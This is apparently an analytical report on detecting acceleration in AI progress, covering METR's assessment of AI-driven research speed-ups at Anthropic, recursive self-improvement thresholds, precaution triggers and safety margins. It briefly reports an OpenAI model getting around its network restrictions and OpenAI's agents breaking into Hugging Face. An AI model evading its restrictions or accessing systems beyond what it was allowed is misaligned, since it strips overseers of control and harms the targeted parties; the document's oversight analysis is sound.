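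Anyone who claims that progress is "twice as fast" is assuming that a point near the top of the index represents as much progress as a point near the bottom. Stretching only the top of the scale would make steady progress look like acceleration. Doubling every number on the index would not have this effect, because the ratio of the old and new rates would stay the same.

### How to estimate a change of slope

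One common method is to plot the index values of the leading models against their dates, choose a break date τ, and fit two straight lines that meet there:

C(t) = a + b·t + c·max(0, t − τ)

The index rises by b points a year before the break and by b + c points a year after it, so the speed-up is (b + c)/b.

Detecting a speed-up takes time. If researchers already know the old trend and the break date, and scores typically miss the line by σ points, the standard error of c is:

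SE(c) = σ / √( Σ(tᵢ − τ)² )

The sum covers the models after the break. Suppose the rate doubles from 15 to 30 points a year, a new leading model appears every two months, and σ is 2 points. After the first new model, the standard error is 12 points a year, so the true increase of 15 is 1.25 standard errors. After the second, the standard error falls to 5.4 and the increase is 2.8 standard errors. The company therefore needs about four months to be reasonably sure, and longer in practice because the old trend and the break date are also uncertain.

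Distinguishing a lasting change of speed from a single jump takes even longer. In the next example, one company makes a one-off improvement of 6 points and then returns to its old pace of 15 points a year. Another permanently doubles its pace. The ratio is each company's gain divided by the gain it would have made at the old pace.

| Time since the break | Gain after a one-off leap | Ratio | Gain at double the pace | Ratio |
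|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 8.5 points | 3.4 | 5 points | 2.0 |
| 6 months | 13.5 points | 1.8 | 15 points | 2.0 |
| 12 months | 21 points | 1.4 | 30 points | 2.0 |

After two months, the company with the one-off improvement appears to be speeding up more. After six months, the two companies are almost level. The difference becomes clear only later, and by then the company with the lasting speed-up has made two years of progress in one.

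### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of break

Anthropic faced this problem in April 2026, when Claude Mythos Preview scored well above the AECI trend. In the model's system card, the company estimated how much the trend's slope had changed, trying different models as the point where the change began.

| Break placed at | Points a year before | Points a year after | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
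| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 |

Both ratios come from the same scores. The higher one depends almost entirely on Mythos Preview, the only new leading model after Opus 4.6. Anthropic announced it 61 days after Opus 4.6. If the company had waited another 30 days, the same score would have given a ratio of about 2.9.

It is also unclear which date to use for Mythos Preview. According to *Same Song, New Ticker*, a critical blog post on techtrenches.dev, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, later wrote on X that the company had held Mythos back from February to June. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so dating Mythos Preview to that month would leave a gap of a few weeks at most between the two models and make the ratio much higher.

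The old rate is uncertain as well. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which came out nine days after the Mythos announcement, Anthropic fitted a line to eight earlier models and got 13.6 points a year. Against that baseline, 28.8 points a year would be a 2.1-fold speed-up, not a 1.86-fold one. (The comparison is rough, since Anthropic may have recalculated the scores between the two cards.)

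Opus 4.7 was also the best early evidence that Mythos Preview's jump might be a one-off. Opus 4.7 was only 1.0 point above the old trend, within the margin of error, whereas Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead. If AI help had already doubled the pace of all Anthropic's research, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too, although the company may have done much of the work on it before Mythos Preview was available to help. Leaked information suggested that Mythos Preview belonged to a new class of models larger than Opus, and the first model of a larger size could produce a jump that later models don't repeat. Anthropic attributed the jump to advances by its human researchers but did not disclose them.

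Outside Anthropic, Ramez Naam converted Mythos Preview's score to Epoch's public scale, ECI, on which the model looked roughly on trend. His conversion is shaky, because at least one older model's score on his graph differs from Epoch's published figure. But Anthropic's AECI and Epoch's ECI can disagree even without a mistake, because Anthropic's internal benchmarks may cover the skills its researchers have worked hardest to improve.

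In April, Anthropic had good evidence from its own index that one model was about five months early, but little evidence about whether the next models would be early too.

### What METR found inside Anthropic

METR was able to use data on more models over a longer period. Its staff worked on the assessment from 12 August to 29 October 2026. thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes their account of the data at length. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.) Anthropic gave METR scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and efficiency gains, internal staff surveys, and documents on research AI had done by itself. METR also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld information it considered too sensitive.

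The unreleased models included three that METR calls Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. Anthropic finished training them between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* With these models included, a single leap at Mythos and no other change of pace no longer explains Anthropic's progress. As thezvi points out, someone who looks only at the public models can still argue for that explanation. A company that keeps its best models private can therefore appear to be progressing more slowly than it is.

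METR estimated that Anthropic's AECI scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). If the earlier rate was 15 points a year, the new one is about 28. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, thezvi writes that five AECI points roughly double a model's chance of success at a given task. That can be true only of tasks the model usually fails.

This is much stronger evidence of a lasting change than Anthropic had in April. With an old rate of 15 points a year, a single leap would have to add about 13.5 points to produce a ratio of 1.9 after a full year, more than twice the 5.8 points by which Mythos Preview beat the trend. Anthropic came to a similar view in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, quoted by thezvi, writing that its scores are now "better modeled by a change of slope" than by the one-time leap it had reported earlier.

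Most of the METR staff on the project thought that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast on well-specified tasks as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they wouldn't have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It makes sense that this range is wider than the confidence interval for the slope, because the interval measures how closely the scores follow a line, not whether the index measures the right abilities.

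uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, a German republication of METR's summary, includes its reasons for thinking that the estimate could be wrong in either direction. The index consists mainly of tasks whose results are easy to check. Developers can train a model on such tasks by rewarding correct answers automatically, and Newsroom America notes that this works much less well for something like choosing a new direction for research. Progress on the index may therefore be faster than progress in research as a whole.

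Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would inflate the ratio. If a more normal rate were 18 points a year instead of 15, for example, the same recent progress would be a 1.6-fold speed-up. But some growth rates have risen further in recent months, and AECI has sometimes understated how much a model's practical effect has grown.

### How much of the speed-up came from AI?

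METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It thought Anthropic's heavy use of AI in its own research probably accounted for most of the current acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. METR heard that AI mostly helped people do research and rarely did it alone. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said many of METR's conclusions matched his own.

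The size of AI's contribution is much harder to determine. According to The Indian Express, employees with access to the best internal model reported in informal polls and interviews that it made them, on average, about 12 times as productive. That was double the gain they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier.

Researchers disagree about what such a number would mean for overall progress, which also depends on computing power and on how long experiments take. Anthropic has estimated that employees would have to become about 40 times as productive for the pace of progress to double. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, estimated that a fourfold gain in productivity would make progress 1.75 times as fast. A 12-fold gain falls far short of a doubling on Anthropic's figures but probably exceeds one on Greenblatt's, so even accurate poll answers can't show whether the pace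 has doubled.

The feedback loop that developers fear gets stronger as AI does more of the work. METR found no sign that a shortage of data, computing power or new ideas would stop further progress in the next 12 months. But it had little confidence in that finding, because its view of these obstacles changed several times as it received more details.

Outsiders can't examine the analysis of the obstacles because Anthropic redacted it, along with much else in METR's report of about 100 pages. In exchange for access, METR had agreed to let Anthropic redact any non-public information. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial grounds and said the details could show other developers how to go faster.

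That danger is real, but the redactions mean the public has to take the conclusion largely on trust. thezvi thinks the report implies that the hidden evidence is stronger than the published index. It may be, but METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that its staff were unsure how to combine it.

### Did Anthropic cross its own threshold?

Anthropic's policy contains a threshold for AI that fully automates the company's research or brings about what Ajeya Cotra of METR calls "dramatic acceleration". Anthropic looks for a doubling of the pace of progress as the sign of such acceleration. The threshold applies if the company "observe[s] or expect[s]" that much acceleration, so a forecast can be enough to meet it.

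AI was already close to doubling the speed of Anthropic's research in the summer. The public version of the company's *Risk Report* (2026), from August, stated that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In it, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two and thought this more likely too high than too low, but still considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR's wording is better because the difference between 1.97 and two is tiny compared with the uncertainty in these estimates, and "not yet" suggests that Anthropic had found the speed-up to be below two.

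METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but also calls it "plausible" that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. These judgements are compatible because an early warning should come before the risk is high.

On 1 September, between the company's August report and METR's review, Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5.1 described the model's ability to speed up research as "in line with current trends". This offers limited reassurance, because if the trend itself has become twice as steep, a model can be on trend and still be part of the acceleration that the threshold is supposed to catch.

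Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version on 9 November. The two models differ only in their safeguards, so one judgement about AI research covers both. Anthropic estimated that using the model sped up its research by a factor of 1.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.62 to 2.28, and concluded that the pace had not doubled. To gauge the uncertainty, the company had recalculated the estimate 100 times, and 32 of the results were 2 or more.

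thezvi argued that Anthropic could not say with confidence that it was below a threshold of 2 when the interval extended well above it. The objection is sound if the company has to rule out a doubling, as it had to rule out danger from biology under its older policy. If it only has to give its best guess, an estimate of 1.88 is enough. Cotra took a firmer view after reading METR's report and the policy, and wrote that the threshold appeared to have been crossed already.

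A better defence of Anthropic's verdict is that the ratio measures the whole speed-up, not only the part that AI caused. Suppose AI accounted for 60% of the extra pace. Without it, Anthropic would have progressed at 1 + 0.4 × 0.88, or about 1.35 times the old rate. AI would then have sped up research by a factor of 1.88/1.35, or about 1.4. This calculation probably understates AI's contribution, because Anthropic's researchers already had some AI help before October 2025. Still, it shows that the company could have been right about Mythos 5.2 even if the true ratio was slightly above 2.

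METR tested an early version of the model, which was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. METR thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate Anthropic's research, but wasn't certain. According to Anthropic, the model solved a clear majority of an internal set of research tasks that represent about a month of unpublished academic work. It also came close to full marks on a long task, where earlier models had solved between half and three-quarters. thezvi suspects that Anthropic weakened the released version to stay below a factor of 2, but the only evidence for this is the difference between the two versions.

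On 10 November, one day after the release, Anthropic declared in an updated filing for its stock-market listing that it had met the threshold. It cited its overall rate of progress and its expectations of future models, but not what it had observed from current models. The filing doesn't strictly contradict the system card, because it concerned the company's direction rather than one model. But Anthropic presumably had much the same expectations the day before, and someone who read only the system card would have thought the company was still below the threshold.

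Relying on a forecast lets a company raise the alarm earlier. If it waited for a year of clear data, it would do so long after research had sped up. In the same filing, Anthropic warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. METR (2026) had advised Anthropic in May to report more leading indicators for a similar reason. However, outsiders can check a forecast only if the company publishes the basis for it, and Anthropic had redacted much of the relevant evidence five days earlier.

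### The delay and the waiting period

On 30 November, Amodei published an essay saying that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text and other data. The news site Axios covered the essay in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026), and *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the passage about the delay.

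Amodei wrote that the delay was mainly to give Anthropic time to improve the security of its model weights and the quality of its alignment, meaning how reliably the model behaves as intended. He added that no safety or security incident had prompted the delay. He didn't cite the threshold, AECI or the determination of 10 November as a reason.

The dates also make it unlikely that the determination caused the delay. Anthropic disclosed a pretraining delay of "more than a month" in its 26 October filing, according to techtrenches.dev. That was ten days before METR's report and fifteen days before the determination, though Anthropic had seen its own internal data earlier.

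Speed matters to Amodei's wider argument. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "everything is happening faster" and that developers need to slow down enough to manage the risks. He proposes legislation with speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. At 1.9 times the old pace, stopping all progress for six weeks would lose about as much progress as used to take eleven weeks. The actual loss from a delay is probably smaller, because a company can keep improving its existing models while it waits to pretrain a new one.

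A second measure targets the feedback loop more directly. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research on making later models more capable. Work on alignment, security and safety is exempt. According to techtrenches.dev, Amodei calls the rule an experiment and wants Congress to require every leading developer to wait 60 to 90 days.

A 14-day wait would slow research only slightly, because employees can still use the previous model. Suppose the old model speeds up research by a factor of 1.7 and the new one by 1.9. Using the old one for 14 days loses 14 × (1 − 1.7/1.9), or about a day and a half of progress. By the same calculation, a 90-day wait would lose nine or ten days. The larger benefit may be that testers have time to examine a new model before it helps build the next one.

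techtrenches.dev objects that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining, and that Anthropic itself decides which work counts as safety research. Both criticisms are fair. Amodei says that Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. They could check the delay and the 14-day rule if Anthropic showed them its original schedule and its records of how staff use each new model.

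## Is a jump in scores a good reason for precaution?

A jump in scores can be a good reason to add temporary safeguards, even though it rarely shows that a model is dangerous. Whether it is depends mostly on how likely the danger was before the jump and how burdensome the safeguards are.

The argument for precaution is that a model that does far better than expected on one test has probably also improved at things nobody tested, because abilities tend to improve together. Developers test only a small part of what a model can do, and checking its other abilities takes months. The laboratory trial with novices took eight months from its first session to its published results, and METR published results from its longer tasks nine months after the old ones proved too easy for Opus 4.6.

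In the meantime, the developer has to release the model or hold it back. If the model turns out to be dangerous, releasing it may do far more harm than a few months' delay would have. The developer can also lift a safeguard once the model passes a better test, but it can't undo an attack or take back published model weights.

### A worked example

All the numbers in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 5% chance that its new model has crossed a dangerous threshold. The model then scores far above the trend on a general benchmark. The developer believes that such a jump is four times as likely from a model that has crossed the threshold as from one that hasn't. Bayes' rule multiplies the odds of danger by this ratio:

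(0.05 / 0.95) × 4 ≈ 0.21

Odds of 0.21 correspond to a probability of 0.21 / 1.21, or about 17%, so the model is still probably harmless. To decide what to do, the developer compares the cost of the precaution, C, with the loss it would avert if the model were dangerous, L. With a probability of danger p, the precaution is worth its cost if:

p × L > C, or p > C / L

If the burden of the precaution is a tenth of the loss it averts, the break-even probability is 10%. The jump raises the developer's estimate from below 10% to above it and so changes the decision, though it would not do so from many other starting estimates.

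| Chance of danger before the jump | Chance after the jump | Best decision if break-even is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | No precaution, before or after |
| 5% | 17% | Precaution only after the jump |
| 20% | 50% | Precaution before and after |

With these numbers, the jump matters only if the starting estimate is between about 2.7% and 10%. Above 10%, the developer should already have acted without waiting for a jump. OpenAI reasoned this way about ChatGPT agent, which was only slightly better than earlier models that were already close to the threshold.

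The ratio of four is hard to defend. Suppose it comes from a 40% chance of a jump if the model is dangerous and a 10% chance if it isn't. Suppose also that, in one case in five, a new harness or a change to the tasks would produce a jump regardless of what the model could do. The chances of a jump then rise to 52% and 28%, the ratio falls to 1.9, and the probability of danger after a jump is 9%, which is below break-even. Checking whether the harness changed may take an afternoon, so it makes sense to check before restricting a model for months.

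The ratio of cost to loss is even less certain. The loss, L, should include only what the safeguard would prevent. If L included all the damage from a pandemic, the ratio could be a thousandth or less, and developers following the formula would restrict almost every model whether or not its scores had jumped. If there is a 1% chance that anyone both tries the attack and succeeds only because of the model, L is a hundredth of that damage. People who agree about a model's abilities can therefore still disagree about precaution, because they disagree about how many attackers there are and what stops them.

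A developer may also need to act without a jump, when a model scores too high for a test to rule out danger. In the first section's example, failing an easier test lowered the chance of danger from 10% to 1.4%, and passing it raised the chance to about 15%. If break-even is 10%, the developer should add safeguards after a pass, even if it could safely release the model after a fail. Anthropic's decision about Claude Opus 4 largely followed this reasoning. A few months earlier, Lawrence Chan of METR had pointed out in Transformer's *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break* that developers implicitly relied on low scores to justify releasing their models.

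### How much does it help that a precaution is reversible?

Suppose a model will be on sale for 24 months and a better test will be ready after six. A permanent restriction would mean 24 months of lost use. If the developer instead lifts the restriction after six months unless the test finds danger, and there is a 17% chance that it does, the expected loss is 6 + 0.17 × 18, or about nine months. As long as the test gives the right answer, this prevents the same harm as a permanent restriction.

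Developers have ended some precautions quickly. According to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models in September 2026 after one of them got around its network restrictions, and resumed 11 days later. The halt shows that a large developer can stop and restart its work, but because an incident caused it, it doesn't show that better tests lead companies to lift restrictions.

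Precautions prompted by a test score may last longer because developers keep releasing stronger models. Anthropic said it could remove the ASL-3 protections if Opus 4 proved to be below the threshold. Within a year, it concluded that a newer model had probably crossed that threshold. By the time a developer establishes that one model doesn't need the safeguards, its successor may need them, so the developer may never be able to remove them.

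### The safety margin

A developer needs time to confirm a test result and build safeguards, so the alarm has to trigger at a level of ability below the dangerous one. The gap between the two levels is the safety margin.

Suppose models become dangerous at a time horizon of 160 hours, about a month of work. Horizons double every four months, and further testing and new safeguards together take eight months. Horizons double twice in that time, so the alarm must sound at 40 hours, a quarter of the dangerous level. More generally, with preparation time T and doubling time d:

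alarm level = dangerous level × 2^(−T/d)

The alarm level falls quickly if the assumptions get worse.

| Assumptions | Alarm level |
|---|---|
| Basic case | 40 hours |
| The developer tests only every six months | 14 hours |
| Tests show only half of the model's true horizon | 20 hours on the test |
| Horizons double every two months | 10 hours |
| All three problems at once | About 40 minutes on the test |

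When tests are infrequent, a model line can pass the alarm level just after one test and go unnoticed until the next, which adds as much as six months to the time the developer needs. In the last row, the alarm would sound for most models that companies now sell. A wider margin would help a developer in that position very little. It has to shorten the preparation time instead, for example by building safeguards before it knows whether it needs them. Anthropic did this in 2025, when it decided to protect its next leading model before testing it.

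A jump can use up nearly all of the margin at once. Suppose one model has a horizon of 35 hours, just below the alarm, and the next has a horizon of 140 hours. At the usual pace, models will reach 160 hours about three weeks later, which is too little time for the developer to do eight months of work.

A low ceiling causes a different problem, because a developer cannot set a reliable alarm above it. METR's old tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so a developer that wanted an alarm at 40 hours would have to set it at 16, about five months earlier than necessary. After that, the test could not show how much of the margin was left, because it could not reliably distinguish a horizon of 20 hours from one of 150.

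Percentage scores can also make the remaining time look longer than it is. If the success curve is as shallow as the one for Opus 4.6, a model with a 40-hour horizon already completes about 30% of 160-hour tasks. A developer that tests with tasks of the dangerous length should therefore treat 30% as the warning level, because waiting for 50% leaves it no time.

### What should set off the alarm?

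Developers' policies include triggers, which are rules set in advance for when they must test a model again or add safeguards. Early policies mostly used effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for more efficient training methods. Anthropic's first policy, from September 2023, called for new tests whenever effective compute had grown fourfold, and at least every three months. Under its first framework, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning.

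Anthropic also aimed for a sixfold safety margin in effective compute between the alarm level and the dangerous level. In the worst case, a model would pass the alarm level just after a test, and its effective compute would grow fourfold before the next one. It would then be only a factor of 1.5 below the dangerous level.

Compute is a convenient trigger because a developer can plan it before training, and it has no ceiling. But it misses gains that come after training. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public ARC-AGI-3 games almost tripled when OpenAI changed two settings without retraining the model. Raw compute would also have been a poor guide to the recent acceleration at Anthropic, since METR concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused it.

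A fixed interval is simpler still, and outsiders can easily check whether a company has kept to it. But the same interval covers more progress when progress speeds up.

An alert score can measure a skill directly relevant to the danger. The three cybersecurity tests that led OpenAI to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High measured such skills. This kind of score depends on good elicitation, and the test may saturate quickly. LAB-Bench, one of the biology benchmarks that Anthropic used for Opus 4, came out in July 2024. By September, according to Transformer, OpenAI's o1-preview had scored 75% on the benchmark's questions about faulty laboratory instructions, close to the experts' 79%. Building a harder test would probably take more than two months.

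A change of trend can also serve as a trigger, as in Anthropic's threshold for automated research, which requires the pace of progress to double. Anthropic defines this as two years of ordinary progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, for example, it would have to grow about 81-fold. The new pace must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI and the fastest rate it has seen under those conditions over at least three model generations. It must also be plausible that automated research caused much of the change. This trigger suits the danger of runaway research, but it would be a bad general alarm, because models that improve at a steady pace also become dangerous eventually.

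On 30 November 2026, OpenAI proposed another measure, under which developers would agree on capability thresholds and show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each one. According to Anews' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), OpenAI would define the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text. Lower perplexity means better prediction, and a model that always gave the correct next piece a probability of 25% would have a perplexity of 4.

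InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity is hard to compare between laboratories and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify OpenAI's published perplexity values, which come from its internal code. A trigger based on perplexity alone could therefore have missed some of the largest recent gains. OpenAI wants to combine perplexity with other evaluations and to focus the first threshold on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

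Some triggers don't require a test. Chris Painter, METR's policy director, suggested in a talk that developers might have to rely on how people use their models or on reports of incidents (Painter (2025), in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security*). Such evidence is more realistic than a benchmark score, but it often comes after harm has begun, as it did when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

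A developer can combine triggers. Suppose a model has a 5% chance of being dangerous before any triggers are checked, and two independent triggers each go off for 70% of dangerous models and 10% of harmless ones.

| Rule | Dangerous models caught | False alarms among harmless models | Chance of danger after an alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either trigger is enough | 91% | 19% | 20% |
| Both triggers must go off | 49% | 1% | 72% |

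A sensible policy could use both rules. If either trigger is met, the developer runs more tests and adds the less burdensome safeguards. If both are met, it also imposes the most burdensome ones. Real triggers are rarely independent, since a model that has seen the answers to one test may have seen the answers to another, so real combinations will work less well than these.

### What companies and the EU code require

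The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) is voluntary, but companies can use it to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. It sets out two levels of testing. Developers run lighter tests at trigger points they choose and justify in advance, such as dates, amounts of training compute, or changes in the tools a model can use. They carry out a full risk assessment before release, and again if they have good reason to think an earlier one no longer holds. METR (2025) wrote an example framework with the same two levels.

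The code also requires a safety margin to allow for improvements after the assessment, tests that understate a model's abilities, and safeguards that attackers get around. In its framework, the developer must estimate when its models will exceed the highest risk tier they have already reached. If the risk is unacceptable, or foreseeably will be soon, the developer has to act before going any further.

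The code doesn't automatically require new safeguards when scores jump. But a developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office if something has seriously undermined its case that the risk is acceptable. The code's examples include a material change in a model's capabilities and developments that undermine the validity of earlier tests. A company that had based its case on a benchmark like SWE-bench Pro would probably have to update its report after an audit found 30% of the tasks broken. Companies must also update the reports for their most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If ability doubles every four months, a report can understate it by a factor of 2.8 before the next update is due.

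AI Frontiers' *How the EU's Code of Practice Advances AI Safety* argues that the code makes companies decide in advance which capabilities would be unacceptable, so they have less discretion at release. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, judged that the safety chapter went far beyond what the industry was doing. Enforcing the code may be difficult. In a statement included in the Future of Life Institute's online copy, *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting warned when the code appeared that nobody at the AI Office was assigned to follow frontier AI developments.

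Anthropic's own rules cover some jumps. If it releases a model that is significantly more capable than any whose main risks it has publicly analysed, it must publish a new analysis without waiting for the next Risk Report. For a model in internal use, it must publish the analysis within 30 days of deciding that the model could pose significantly higher risks from misalignment or automated research. Neither rule automatically imposes any safeguards.

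OpenAI has moved towards checks at every stage. It was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, although the company was still working out what the documentation should contain.

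OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November, a model had to pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use, and another before release. With a review at each stage, the developer doesn't need a warning sign before it looks for danger. OpenAI acknowledges that its requirements slow down releases.

### Do general benchmarks reveal anything about danger?

Barnett and Thiergart warned that even cyber security questions are an uncertain guide to real attacks. If they are right, a jump in scores on visual puzzles seems even less relevant to biological weapons. Painter says companies often ask him whether even dangerous-capability tests show any added risk, or only that a model can do what people could already do with a search engine.

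The objection is right if a developer treats the jump as proof, but precaution can be justified by much weaker evidence. In the worked example, a jump needs to be only about 2.1 times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one to raise the probability of danger from 5% to 10%. This ratio can differ between fields. GPT-6 Astra's jump on ARC-AGI-3 came with almost no gain on a biology benchmark, so it was little reason to worry about biology. It was a better reason to worry about cyber security, where attackers also have to explore unfamiliar systems, and OpenAI did classify Astra as Critical that month. One case can't establish the size of the ratio, but developers could estimate it by checking how often past jumps came before confirmed dangerous abilities.

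### False alarms and warnings that nobody can refute

If the chance of danger after a jump is 17%, about five alarms in six are false. Each false alarm can keep useful tools from people who would never misuse them. Small companies are hit hardest. Painter reports that one small developer worried it might have to stop research and move a whole team of 30 people to security.

A high rate of false alarms is acceptable if each one is a small enough burden. The 10% break-even already accounts for that burden, but the loss of credibility is harder to include. Suppose that after several false alarms, staff and customers get around half of the safeguards, while the burden stays the same. The precaution then averts half as much harm, so the break-even probability rises from 10% to 20%, and acting at 17% is no longer justified. Developers therefore have a reason to start with narrow safeguards and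 to loosen them when they block too much, as Anthropic did when it cut its biology blocks by about 85%.

A related complaint is that "cannot rule out" can justify a restriction forever. If tests can never set an upper limit on a model's abilities, as Barnett and Thiergart argue, no developer can ever rule out danger, and every model needs the safeguards.

Painter's talk helps explain why this matters politically. He praises if-then commitments, which are promises to add certain safeguards if tests find certain abilities, because people who disagree about the pace of AI can all accept them. Sceptics can agree because they expect the tests to find nothing and so trigger no restrictions. But if a developer restricts a model because its tests are inconclusive, sceptics can be right about the model and still face the restriction.

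The best reply is that the developer can lift the precaution once the probability of danger is low enough, without being certain that the model is harmless. Suppose the developer builds a better test that a dangerous model would fail 10% of the time and a harmless one 80% of the time. If the model fails, the probability of danger falls from 17% to about 2.6%, well below break-even, and the developer should lift the precaution. For this reply to be credible, the developer should name in advance the test and the result that would lift the precaution, or set a date on which it expires unless someone makes a new case for it. Under the EU code, developers should describe what would invalidate their case for accepting a risk, but its measures include no equivalent for imposing a precaution.

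### Do warnings serve the companies that give them?

Sceptics of Claude Mythos Preview accused Anthropic of exaggerating. Some critics go further and suspect a plan to hold back competitors. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks* links to a report, headlined "AI safety or market control?", that Anthropic, OpenAI and others have been accused of slowing AI progress.

An interested party's warning does deserve less weight. Suppose a company likes the publicity it gets from warning that its model might be dangerous, so it would issue the warning 80% of the time if the model were dangerous and 60% of the time if it weren't. An outsider who had put the chance of danger at 5% should then raise it only to 6.6% after hearing the warning. This is a fair way to treat a warning that comes without scores, such as OpenAI's first statement about Astra in August.

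The companies reply that caution costs them money. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and says its September pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, according to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*. These are expensive ways to get attention, but a large company can still gain overall if the same caution becomes a legal duty that a team of 30 people can't afford. The costs are therefore some evidence of sincerity, but independent tests, such as the UK AI Security Institute's tests of Mythos Preview, are better evidence of the danger.

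### Does one developer's restraint help its rivals?

Anthropic uses this objection in its policy to explain why it no longer promises to pause even if its rivals continue. Painter describes an escape clause for this situation from METR's early work on such policies. Under the clause, a company may continue if it thinks the risk is already intolerable and that stopping would make it worse, but it should tell the authorities and call on the state to intervene. An audience member objected that this lets a developer break its commitments as soon as someone else does.

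How strong the objection is depends on what rivals already offer. Suppose a competitor sells an equally capable model without safeguards, and attackers can switch to it, so restricting one's own model prevents only a fifth of the harm. The break-even probability then rises from 10% to 50%, and a 17% chance of danger no longer justifies the restriction. But the objection is weakest right after a real jump, when the developer has a reason to act, because the developer is probably ahead then and attackers have no equally good model to switch to.

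A company also loses little ground to rivals during a short delay. If ability doubles every four months, a rival improves by about 6% during an 11-day halt and 27% during a six-week one. A company with a lead of several months can stop for either period and stay ahead, although a company level with its rivals may feel that it can't risk stopping.

Anthropic's policy partly reflects this difference. If the company has or will soon have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it promises to delay development and release as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk. The promise ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. If the company relies heavily on the argument that rivals pose the same risk anyway, the chief executive, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body,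 must all approve the decision.

OpenAI proposes common standards so that careful developers don't lose ground. These would deal with the objection better than any company's promise, if someone enforced them. As InfoCom points out, the proposal doesn't say how enforcement would work or what part governments would play.

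## What can measure capability beyond the top of a test?

A developer that has added safeguards because its model scored near the top of a test needs another way to find out what the model can do. It can build a harder test, give the model problems that nobody has solved, run an experiment with people, study records of real work, or let outsiders examine its internal data. Only some of these methods can support the conclusion that a model lacks a dangerous capability.

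| Method | Time to a result | Whom the public must trust | Can it support a rule-out? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harder test | Months to build, then days per model | The testers, to get the model's best performance | Yes, until models start to pass |
| Unsolved problems | Days per model | Almost nobody, if software checks the answers | No, because highly capable people fail too |
| Experiment with people | Months | The researchers | Yes, but the models are old by the time it ends |
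| Records of real work | Continuous | The developer | Only if they include the model's failures |
| Outside evaluators | Weeks to months | The evaluators, and the developer to show them what matters | Yes, if the evidence inside the company is good enough |

### Harder tests

Longer tasks are expensive to add because someone has to measure how long they take a person. Early in 2026, a METR researcher, writing in a personal capacity, estimated the cost of adding 50 tasks of 32 hours each to METR's time-horizon suite. If two people complete each task, the human work takes 3,200 hours (50 × 2 × 32). The researcher thought this would easily cost more than a million dollars, excluding task design.

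A million dollars is about $310 an hour, about twice the $150 an hour METR paid software developers for an earlier study. Failed attempts at long tasks could explain the difference. If half of all attempts failed, METR would have to pay for 6,400 hours, which comes to $960,000 at $150 an hour.

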